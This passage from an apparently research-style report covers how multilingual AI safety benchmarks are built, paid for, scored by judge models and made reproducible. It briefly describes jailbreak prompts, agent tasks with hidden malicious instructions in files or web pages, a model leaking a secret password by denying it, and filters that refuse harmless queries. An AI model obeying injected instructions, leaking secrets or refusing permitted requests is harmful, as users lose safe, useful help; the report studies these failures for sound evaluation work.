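Writing items from scratch costs the most but catches harms that the other methods miss. For one benchmark that Mustafa and Wu describe, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on topics such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. An Indonesian team identified seven local categories of harm, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. It also found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese. Work on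 this scale can take a lot of organising; a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages involved more than 20 institutions.

When native speakers write the prompts for each language, a model's results are also harder to compare across languages. If a model gives more unsafe answers to Tattle's Hindi prompts than to MLCommons' English ones, the cause may be the language, the subjects of the prompts or their difficulty.

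The African benchmark could help with this, because participants had to supply an English version of every prompt. An evaluator could run both versions on the same model. But the comparison would be biased, because the organisers kept only prompts that reliably made the target model fail. If the targets failed mainly on the African-language versions, English would look safer than it is. The target models listed by Zindi were also small African ones, one with only 0.4 billion parameters, and the published material does not show how many of the prompts would make a leading hosted model fail.

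Most builders mix the methods. Mustafa and Wu class 25 of the 37 benchmarks as mixed, eight as fully native, two as fully translated and two as synthetic (generated by software). Tattle's set is also mixed. Its experts wrote 852 of the 2,014 prompts, and the team made most of the others from stereotypes and templates the experts suggested. A team with little money should probably translate a core set for comparison, write a smaller native set for local harms, and report the two scores separately.

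### Checking prompts and defining a bad answer

Other speakers need to read the prompts, because a writer easily misses an odd phrase or a confused question. Two people familiar with Indian society checked every new template in BharatBBQ. They agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes can still get past such a check. One template shown in the paper uses the stereotype that South Indians prefer not to speak Hindi. The question that should point to the South Indian appears to be reversed, because it asks who gave a speech in Hindi.

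Tattle lacked the time and money to check its prompts fully. Its staff confirmed that each prompt fitted the category, but the experts did not review one another's work. Tattle suggests that a fuller project could have an odd number of experts review every prompt. The organisers of the African benchmark used language models to judge the prompts, which is risky in languages that the models may handle badly. In describing the process, they mention no review by other speakers.

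The builders must also decide which answers are acceptable. MLCommons' rules treated factual information about a crime as safe. Tattle's experts objected that in India it is illegal to identify the victim of a sexual crime or to reveal the sex of a foetus, so a correct answer can do harm. They also noticed that models answered prompts about self-harm or domestic violence with helplines in other countries, an answer that passes a safety test but is useless to the person asking.

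One solution is to write local rules before scoring. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark in ten low-resource African languages, turned experts' questions into safety policies for particular contexts, with reference answers. IMDA gave its annotators a written guide to borderline cases and advised others to consult people in each country when writing their own. At the Singapore session, the annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 reported cases of bias. Each country had only one annotator for its own language, so one person's idea of bias could shape a country's results.

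### Removing duplicates and documenting the set

Contests attract copies because participants can change a few words and resubmit a prompt. The African benchmark's organisers removed thousands of repeated or barely altered prompts, and only one submission in ten remained after all the checks.

Builders also repeat situations on purpose. BharatBBQ's 392,864 examples come from 323 templates, filled with different names and groups and translated into eight languages. These variations help show whether a model reacts to a surname or to the word for a caste, but they don't add new situations, so the number of templates better indicates how much the benchmark covers.

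Good documentation states who wrote the prompts, how they wrote them and for which models. Small contradictions are common. For example, Tattle counts 24 experts, while *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) counts 23. *Inspect India Evals* describes 50 harmful prompts in five languages, which should make 250, but gives a total of 200. The builders should also state which prompts they have published and which they have withheld, because published prompts risk contaminating models' training data.

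In IMDA's challenge, local languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted cases of bias and English for 30.6 per cent. This suggests that safeguards are weaker in the local languages, but IMDA warns that participants' language skills affected the result. Evaluators also cannot calculate a failure rate for each language, because the total number of attempts, including unsuccessful ones, is missing. The models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

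### Pay and credit

The prize pool for the African benchmark comes to about 16 dollars per participant, or 1.19 dollars for each test in the final set. The money went to the top five places, with prizes from 2,000 dollars down to 400. Teams could have at most four members, so at least 300 of the 320 participants won no money, though they could earn points on the platform. Participants submitted an average of 132 prompts each, which would take more than two hours even at one minute per prompt.

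According to Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees an hour, or about 13.50 dollars, roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. Tattle later shared out leftover budget money, which raised the fee for a 90-minute workshop to about 30 dollars. If all 24 experts had attended all six workshops, the fees would have totalled about 4,400 dollars, or 2.20 dollars per prompt. Tattle thus spent less on its contributors than GSMA and Zindi offered in prizes, but its set is half the size of theirs. These sums exclude staff, computing, translation and counselling.

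There is a reasonable case for contests, since people enter freely and may value the practice or the reputation, and organisers can reach many more writers than a workshop can hold. Most contributors whom Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed cared more about the purpose of the work than about the money. But one of them, a lecturer with a secure salary, admitted that others might not be able to do the same, and a past contributor turned the project down because of the fee. Low or uncertain pay therefore affects a benchmark's content, because it favours writers who can afford to work for little, and they may not be the people who know the harm best.

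An organisation that pays fairly can lose work as a result. Tattle learned that MLCommons had considered its bid expensive during selection, and concluded that it was unlikely to win money for a larger dataset on the same terms. Yet its rate was below the 19 to 54 dollars an hour that another project paid professionals to translate and adapt prompts in 28 languages, according to Mustafa and Wu. It looked expensive only compared with the very low rates for data work in India. A funder could remove this disadvantage by requiring all bidders to pay a minimum rate.

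Crediting contributors costs much less. Tattle's report lists its experts with short biographies, and one contributor asked for credit and a formal licence for the dataset. Tattle considered giving its contributors a say over who may use its datasets, but most thought Tattle should decide. Several would let technology companies have the data free if it protected even a few people, while one wanted more control. Chandhiramowuli helped run the Hindi project, so this is an insider's account, though it does cover what remained unresolved. Zindi's licence lets anyone use the contest data commercially, and its standard rules require the top three entrants to assign Zindi the copyright in their winning solutions.

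### Features that most benchmarks lack

Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. Ten of the benchmarks test general ability and 27 test safety. The table gives the averages for the safety benchmarks.

| Feature | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Separate results for each language | 1.44 |
| Attention to the scarcity of local text | 1.33 |
| Native-authored data | 1.07 |
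| Cultural adaptation | 0.96 |
| Tests for excessive refusal | 0.93 |
| Locally derived harm categories | 0.81 |
| Checks by the community | 0.78 |
| Suitability for systems in use | 0.78 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 |

Eighteen of the 27 benchmarks make no allowance for dialects or for people who mix languages in one sentence, as millions do with Hindi and English. Two of the three that handle this best come from Singapore, where Singlish, the local creole, is widely recognised and the government has invested in AI safety. The African benchmark also includes mixed-language prompts.

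It consists entirely of attacks, so it cannot show whether a model refuses harmless questions too often. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure this systematically. In one of those five, a type of filter that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious blocked 87.1 per cent of harmless Bengali queries.

Benchmarks are most useful when they report results separately for each language. On a measure where 100 is perfect, one safety filter scored 79 for Singlish and 2 for Tamil, which many people in Singapore also speak. Averaging the two scores would have hidden the filter's almost complete failure in Tamil.

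The scores for individual benchmarks are not very reliable. When the second author rescored 12 of them, the new scores matched the originals in only 51 per cent of cases, though they were within one point in 92 per cent. The two scorers agreed least on suitability for systems in use, native-authored data and dialects, and afterwards made the definitions more precise. They agreed much more on local harm categories, so the low average there is more reliable. The review also relies mainly on publications in English and may have missed local work.

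A shortage of skill is probably not the main reason for the gaps. Nine of the ten benchmarks of general ability focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Researchers who can write a good reading test in Yoruba or Quechua already have much of the skill needed to build a safety benchmark, although they would also need people who know the harms.

Mustafa and Wu found only one of these benchmarks that a company had used in its own production work. It was built for Chinese and English and later extended to other languages. The Bengali, Arabic and African sets with the most local content score 0 or 1 for suitability in use, and their builders can do little to raise those scores unless model developers agree to run the tests.

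## How answers are scored, and where machine judges fail

Once a model has answered a benchmark's prompts, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. The usual standard is the judgement of people who speak the language well. These annotators read each prompt and answer, then use a written guide to choose a label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". This takes too long on a large test. At a minute per answer, one person would need 1,000 hours to score the 60,000 answers in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's South Asian study, and about 17 years of full-time work to score the 1.9 million that Zhang and colleagues collected.

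Many researchers score answers with a judge model. They send it the prompt, the answer and the scoring guide, and it returns a label, often with a short explanation. This is quick and cheap, and it spares people from reading thousands of descriptions of violence. But a judge model may be as weak in a language as the model it is scoring. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that judges often overrate performance in low-resource languages. Researchers are most tempted to use judge models for these languages because expert annotators are scarce.

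### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, researchers ask people to label a sample of the same answers and then compare the two sets of labels. Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same label from both. It can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If people label 8 of 100 answers harmful and the judge calls all 100 safe, raw agreement is 92 per cent, even though the judge missed all 8 harmful answers.

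Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the labels would match if the person and the judge each kept their overall share of "safe" and "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. In the example, *p*ₑ is also 0.92, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement of more than 92 per cent across ten languages. That average is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were harmful and how low agreement fell in the worst language.

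Kappa also merges two kinds of error that researchers need to separate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Low sensitivity makes a model look safer than it is, while low specificity makes it look more dangerous.

### The pilot and the multilingual exercise

Some of the most detailed public evidence on judges comes from three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models.

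In the pilot, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model, on public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. The pilot did not test safety. A program, not a judge model, checked the mathematical answers against the correct ones, yet Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American institute's was 96.4. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to different length limits and different rules for extracting the final answer. With the same settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because the institutes had prompted the model differently. The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

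The second exercise, in the months before February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated these from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some languages had only part of the set. Farsi had 248 prompts and Cantonese 148, with no jailbreaking prompts in either. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight models from 2024 and now well out of date, and used a third model, which the report does not name, as the judge.

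Averaged across the languages, human annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half the answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In Japan's own test, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. French matched English overall but was 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. On privacy, English did worse than other languages by up to 14 points.

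At first, the judge's scores had looked fairly similar across languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the errors appeared only when people reviewed the answers. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
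|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

These rates do not reliably show which languages the judge knows best. Kiswahili stayed at or below 5 per cent, although it has far less digital text than Japanese. Each language had its own annotators, and some, including Farsi and Telugu, had only one. Where institutes used jailbreaking prompts, those prompts caused the most disagreement in every language except English, so the rate for Cantonese may be low partly because it was tested without them. It is also unclear exactly what the rates count. France's institute reports disagreement over whether answers were acceptable for 3 per cent of answers, and over whether they were refusals for 8 per cent of answers to most prompts, so the French figure in the table may largely concern refusals.

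Japan's institute published figures that show how many unacceptable answers the judge missed. For each of two models, people labelled 400 answers to prompts from MLCommons. They found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the other, of which it caught 11. The judge flagged no acceptable answers, so raw agreement was 90 per cent for the first model and 95 per cent for the second, but kappa was only 0.62 and 0.52. The judge's labels put the share of unacceptable answers at 10.3 and 2.8 per cent, compared with 20.3 and 7.5 per cent under the human labels. The real error may be larger, because the annotators could see the judge's labels and may have been inclined to accept them.

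The judge's most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It also interpreted answers too literally. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge recorded the secret as safe. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only at the start of an answer, although Farsi speakers often consider a blunt opening refusal impolite. It also rejected a Farsi story about a gunslinger with an Afghan name but accepted the English version, in which he had a Western name.

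### The agentic exercise

The third exercise, reported in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. This exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

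In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a phishing message. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. In the rest, the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, for example by emailing private data to someone with the same name as the intended recipient. Two models judged the full record of each agent's actions. The report names none of the four models, but all are more than a year old.

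The larger agent, a hosted model, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight one passed between 14 and 35 per cent. The larger agent did best in English, but the smaller one did better in French than in English. Agents also failed a task if they refused a harmless request or could not complete it, so a failure did not always mean harm. In Farsi and Telugu, agents often began a harmful task and then used the tools incorrectly. Canada's institute, which scored both languages, expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

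The larger judge disagreed with people 15 to 36 per cent of the time, and the smaller one, which officially supports only English, disagreed 23 to 41 per cent of the time. The table gives results from the language appendices.

| Language | Larger agent's pass rate | Smaller agent's pass rate | Larger judge's disagreement (fraud / leaks) | Smaller judge's disagreement (fraud / leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
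| English | 57% | 24% | 12% / 20% | 16% / 34% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 10% / 20% | 14% / 34% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 9% / 25% | 16% / 28% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 27% / 25% | 44% / 52% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 30% / 45% | 38% / 45% |

Some disagreement figures in the appendices are above the main report's range. The Mandarin figure reaches 65 per cent, which the appendix attributes partly to tasks that people had marked as impossible to assess. The main report excludes those tasks. The institutes also kept the judges' labels off the main annotation sheet this time, after annotators had seen them in the second exercise. More independent annotation may therefore explain some of the rise in disagreement since then, though the tasks were also harder to judge and the models were different.

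Judges were usually too lenient. One classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and another recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had started the task. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

A judge's errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Japan's institute compared one judge with human annotators on one agent's English results. The judge passed 66 per cent of the openly harmful tasks, while the annotators passed 49 per cent. On tasks with a hidden instruction, the judge passed 26 per cent and the annotators passed 66 per cent. Both passed the same share of the remaining tasks. Because both passed 56 per cent of all 156 tasks, anyone comparing only the totals would miss these disagreements and rate the judge as excellent.

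A separate part of the exercise tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles. Most changes to the agents' instructions and tools made little difference, but the choice of puzzle set mattered a lot. Unlike most questions about harm, such puzzles have a definite solution, so researchers need a judge only to study how an agent reached it.

### How judge errors hide a gap between languages

A judge that misses more harm in one language than another can hide a real difference in safety. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the true rate of harmful answers and the rate the judge reports:

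observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the harm the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of prompts in English and 10 per cent in Kiswahili. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in English but only 0.60 in Kiswahili, and its specificity is 0.98 in both. These numbers are invented, but a sensitivity of 0.60 is higher than the judge achieved on either model in Japan's data. The observed rates are then:

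- English: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.7 per cent
- Kiswahili: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 7.8 per cent

The model is twice as dangerous in Kiswahili, but the judge's scores show a difference of about one percentage point. In a test with 500 prompts per language, that is about six answers, which could easily be chance. If the judge's sensitivity in Kiswahili fell to 0.48, the measured difference would disappear.

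Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. For Kiswahili it gives (0.078 − 0.02) / 0.58, or 10 per cent. The judge's error rates must come from the same language as the answers it scores. Using the English sensitivity of 0.95 would lower the Kiswahili estimate to 6.2 per cent and hide most of the gap.

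### How many answers people need to check

Evaluators learn a judge's error rates by having people check some of the answers it has scored. The fewer they check, the less certain the correction. Let *p* be the observed rate among *n* answers scored by the judge, *t* the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. If people check *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

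[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

The table applies this to the invented example. It assumes that the judge scores 2,000 answers per language, that people check a random sample, and that the evaluator wants an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. For comparison, it includes human scoring without a judge and PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's labels on the other answers.

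| Method | Answers people check in English | Answers people check in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 120 | about 970 |
| Human scoring only | about 200 | about 380 |
| PPI++ | about 75 | about 240 |

The correction saves work in English, where the judge is good, but in Kiswahili it takes more than twice as much human work as ignoring the judge. A team testing one model in a language that the judge handles badly should therefore use PPI++ or score a random sample by hand. At one minute per answer and the $13.50 an hour that Tattle paid, even 970 checks by one annotator would cost about $220, so cost is a poor reason to skip them. Checking agents' records would cost more because they take longer to read.

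The older correction may still be worth using when a team tests many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that evaluators can reuse the same human checks for other models if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI++ needs new labels for each model. On the figures above, reuse would become cheaper than PPI++ with the fifth model in Kiswahili. That condition of stable error rates is demanding. In the agentic exercise, the smaller judge disagreed with people on 22 per cent of one agent's fraud tasks in Kiswahili and 53 per cent of the other's. A few new human checks for each model would show whether the old error rates still apply.

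The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It also doesn't work when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a working transaction system. In one batch, the judge reported no failures, and only human checks could show how many there were.

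For very safe models, the judge can instead overstate the rate of harmful answers. If 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful and the judge has the English error rates above, it will flag 2.9 per cent as harmful, and two thirds of those will be harmless. Small differences between the best hosted models can therefore come entirely from false alarms.

### When people disagree for good reasons

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people who understand an answer can still disagree about how to label it. Four Korean reviewers in the multilingual exercise often disagreed, and one person sometimes chose a different label on a second reading. A French annotator and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answer gave enough detail to act on.

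Some disagreements arise because laws and circumstances differ between places. One prompt asked for help copying a poem by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian annotator pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was not harmful there. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also notes that the same output can be low risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Other disagreements are with the scoring guide itself. It accepted instructions for making a fake video of a public figure if they came with a warning. The Cantonese annotator applied this rule but thought it questionable.

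Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so disagreement between annotators does not explain most of the gap. Such disagreement does limit what a machine judge can achieve. If two careful annotators agree on only 85 per cent of answers, a judge that agrees with one of them 95 per cent of the time has probably learned that person's opinions.

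Evaluators can reduce disagreement by writing clearer rules. Settling it by majority vote may erase a minority's better knowledge of a harm. Having at least two people label the same sample without seeing the machine judge's labels, and publishing how often they agree, is more informative. A scale can also help. Japan's institute used two yes-or-no questions to sort answers into refusals, other acceptable answers and unacceptable ones. Answers that nobody can understand need a separate label.

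### Whether newer judges do better

Newer judges appear to be considerably better in some languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared its judge's safe-or-unsafe labels with those of native speakers and found a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The judge in Japan's data scored 0.62 and 0.52. The two tests used different prompts and scoring guides, which may account for some of the improvement. Hindi, Bengali and Marathi also have far more digital text than Twi or Khmer, so a good kappa in Hindi is weak evidence of a judge's sensitivity in Twi or Khmer.

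Current models still make mistakes on simpler tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.87, and 91 of the 94 other pairs. The study then applied these error rates to comparisons between two human reviewers. It acknowledged that this relied on an untested assumption, as the test had included no such pairs. Evaluators make a bigger assumption when they rely on a judge in Hausa after checking it only in English.

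Using several judges is a partial solution. Zhang and colleagues found that switching to other judge models changed their unsafe rates only slightly, so their results are less likely to reflect one judge's errors. But models trained on similar text can make the same errors and agree on a wrong answer.

A judge that flags nearly everything can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Canada's institute suggested adding a small safety filter, Granite Guardian, after it flagged 96.5 per cent of the Telugu prompts on sensitive information. The user's own request was harmless in 50 of the 79 tasks, so the filter must have flagged nearly all of the harmless requests too. To detect this problem, evaluators need harmless examples in every language they test, labelled by speakers of that language.

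## What makes an evaluation repeatable

Anyone who relies on a test result can check it by running the same test on the same model again to see whether the score changes. An outsider can write new prompts on the same question and see whether they lead to the same conclusion. Later evaluators can run the test on newer models to find out whether safety has improved.

Researchers usually call a result reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and replicable if separate studies give consistent results using their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, used the opposite definitions until it swapped them, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024).

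A reproducible result can still be wrong. If a judge model always misreads Telugu in the same way, every rerun gives the same wrong score. A result can also be reproducible without being replicable. Aziz and colleagues found a large safety gap between languages in Gemma 2, while Lee and colleagues, using other prompts and languages, found almost none. Each team might well get its original result again if it reran its own evaluation.

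### Why the same test gives different scores

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but even at temperature zero a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one test of tool-using agents 23 times, with the same 95 tasks and settings. The success rate ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the scoring software, which wrote new criteria for each task on every run. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 10 points about one time in five. The average of nine runs would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

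An evaluation's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of the results for individual prompts change. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge model on the same answers, the total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 per cent of prompts. An evaluator who publishes a list of the Hausa prompts that a model failed might therefore get a rather different list after rerunning the same judge.

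Differences in set-up can affect a model's score more than chance does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of general knowledge because the testing software differed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, found that changing the prompt format cut one model's accuracy on a set of questions from about 60 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

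Rankings are especially fragile. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking thousands of times with random selections of the prompts. The worst model stayed last in 99 per cent of the recalculations, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68 per cent. Sarkar had also tested some prompts more than once, and a different but equally reasonable rule for combining those results changed the figures for four of the models.

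### What evaluators need to record

The records an evaluator should keep depend on what others will want to do with the test.

| Purpose | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Prompts, exact model version, provider, date, system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), temperature, length and time limits, number of runs, judge model and its scoring prompt, code |
| Check the conclusion with new data | Definitions of each harm, how the team found its writers and translators, scoring guide, human checks of the judge, results for each language with their uncertainty |
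| Test later models | Everything needed for a rerun, plus all raw answers, the version of the test and the results of a model that will stay available |

The raw answers are the most valuable item, because nobody can recreate them once a model is no longer available. A Telugu speaker could use them to rescore a 2026 test in 2028, or a team could apply a better judge. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs and could still check most of the analysis after half of the ranked models had disappeared. Sarkar writes that half the paper would be unfalsifiable with summaries alone.

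Length and time limits can decide an evaluation's result. Sarkar's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slower models as failed connections. An early version of the study concluded that models from two Chinese companies were inaccessible, a finding Sarkar later withdrew. In a follow-up with 11 models, eight failed with a limit of 1,500 output tokens, and all eight succeeded with 8,000. Limits that are ample for English may be too low for Odia or Amharic.

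Few published results include such details. Batzner and colleagues examined results in 31 reporting formats. On average across the formats, only 23 per cent of records gave the temperature and 27 per cent named the platform that ran the model.

### When hosted models change or disappear

Even a well-documented evaluation can't be repeated if the model is no longer available. Sarkar took measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models and ten of the 15 that the study names, so nobody can now run the original study on that service.

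*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that several companies can also replace a model without changing its name. To detect a switch, the study had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. An evaluator could do the same with a few dozen prompts in each language, but would need to run them twice on the first day to measure how much the answers vary without a switch.

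Open-weight models largely solve this problem because an evaluator can download and keep them. The models in Sarkar's ranking had open weights, so someone with suitable hardware could still run the four that the provider withdrew. The results might differ, though, because Sarkar could not verify exactly which version the provider had been running. The same weights can also behave differently under different software, so a team should save the software as well.

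A saved model is useful as a fixed reference point even when a team mainly wants to study hosted models. Suppose the team tests the same open-weight model every year, and its unsafe rate rises from 8 to 12 per cent. Because the model has not changed, the rise must be due to chance or to stricter prompts or scoring. If the prompts or scoring did become stricter, that probably also explains part of any rise in the hosted models' rates.

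*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons uses reference models in its AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons takes the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A tested model is graded "Good" if its share of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that score. Because the same judges score the tested model and the reference models, some of the judges' errors cancel out. But MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, so a model's grade could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. Anyone tracking changes over time therefore needs a fixed reference.

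Testing later models also requires continued access to models and computing. Adan and colleagues examined five African projects that measured models' abilities, and no project documented access to computing after it ended.

### Open tools and a shared format

Evaluators can use existing testing software instead of writing their own. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is free and open source. The user specifies the prompts, any tools the model may use and the scoring method, and Inspect runs the test and logs the settings and answers. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is also open source and combines benchmarks with red teaming.

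Shared tools matter most to organisations with little money. *Driving Social Good with AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes a February 2026 panel at which Tattle's Tarunima Prabhakar argued that groups in India lack the resources to build the same system six times. At the same panel, the non-profit Humane Intelligence announced that it would release its red-teaming software under an open licence later that year.

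Open software does not always make a result reproducible. MLCommons publishes the program that runs AILuminate, but not the official prompts or the details of the judges, so outsiders cannot recalculate an official grade.

Different tools save results in incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever, a project that Batzner and colleagues describe, offers a common format. Each run gets a single file that records who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what each score means. Unknown settings are marked as unknown rather than filled in with a default. A second, optional file holds the individual prompts and answers. By May 2026, the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

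The project supplies converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and a third widely used tool, but not from Moonshot. A team that uses Moonshot may have to write its own converter.

Checking individual answers can reveal errors that don't show up in total scores. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's tests on three models and compared each answer's score with the official records. In one test, the two runs had used different examples because the data were in a different order. In another, the official answers from one family of models were blank, and HELM had scored them as zero.

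### Publishing prompts without spoiling the test

If evaluators publish all their prompts, anyone can check them, but the risk of contamination rises. A model can learn to refuse those exact prompts while still answering similar ones.

Translation makes contamination harder to detect. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. A model that has learned the English prompts may therefore do well on a new Hausa translation that has never been online. Prompts originally written in the target language avoid this problem, though they can also leak once someone publishes them.

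AILuminate deals with the conflict by publishing a sample of its prompts and withholding the rest. For the first English version, MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons uses the other for official grades and keeps reserve prompts to rotate into it.

Choosing at random which prompts to publish allows a simple check for contamination. The public and withheld prompts should be equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the public ones has probably seen them. On a small benchmark, this check can detect only large effects. If a regional team publishes 200 of its 1,000 prompts and a fifth of a model's answers are unsafe, chance alone could produce a gap of six percentage points.

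MLCommons does not reveal which models act as judges in its benchmark, because a developer could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from properly studying the judges' errors, which Ghosh and colleagues think are the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark. They also report that the judges wrongly flag many safe answers. Publishing the judges' error rates for each language would be a reasonable compromise.

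Any fixed set of prompts will eventually leak or go out of date, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends renewing prompts on a schedule. MLCommons requires developers who cite results from an old version to label those results obsolete. But new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores may not be comparable with those from earlier years. Running both sets on the same saved open-weight model during the changeover shows how much the difficulty has changed, at least for that model.

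Some prompts are too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain technical details that would help an attacker. Translation increases the risk because more people handle the text, often including outside translation and labelling services. For such tests, the Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the method and overall results and giving only vetted people access to the prompts. American export controls may also restrict who can see them. A Swahili speaker in Nairobi might need legal clearance to check a translation of an American test, so this work will be slower and more expensive than testing for everyday harms.

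### Who would hold the withheld prompts

Someone has to keep the withheld set and run tests with it. MLCommons, an American non-profit, does this for AILuminate and owns all the prompts its main suppliers wrote. If regional benchmarks follow the same arrangement, local experts could write the prompts and then need permission from abroad to use them.

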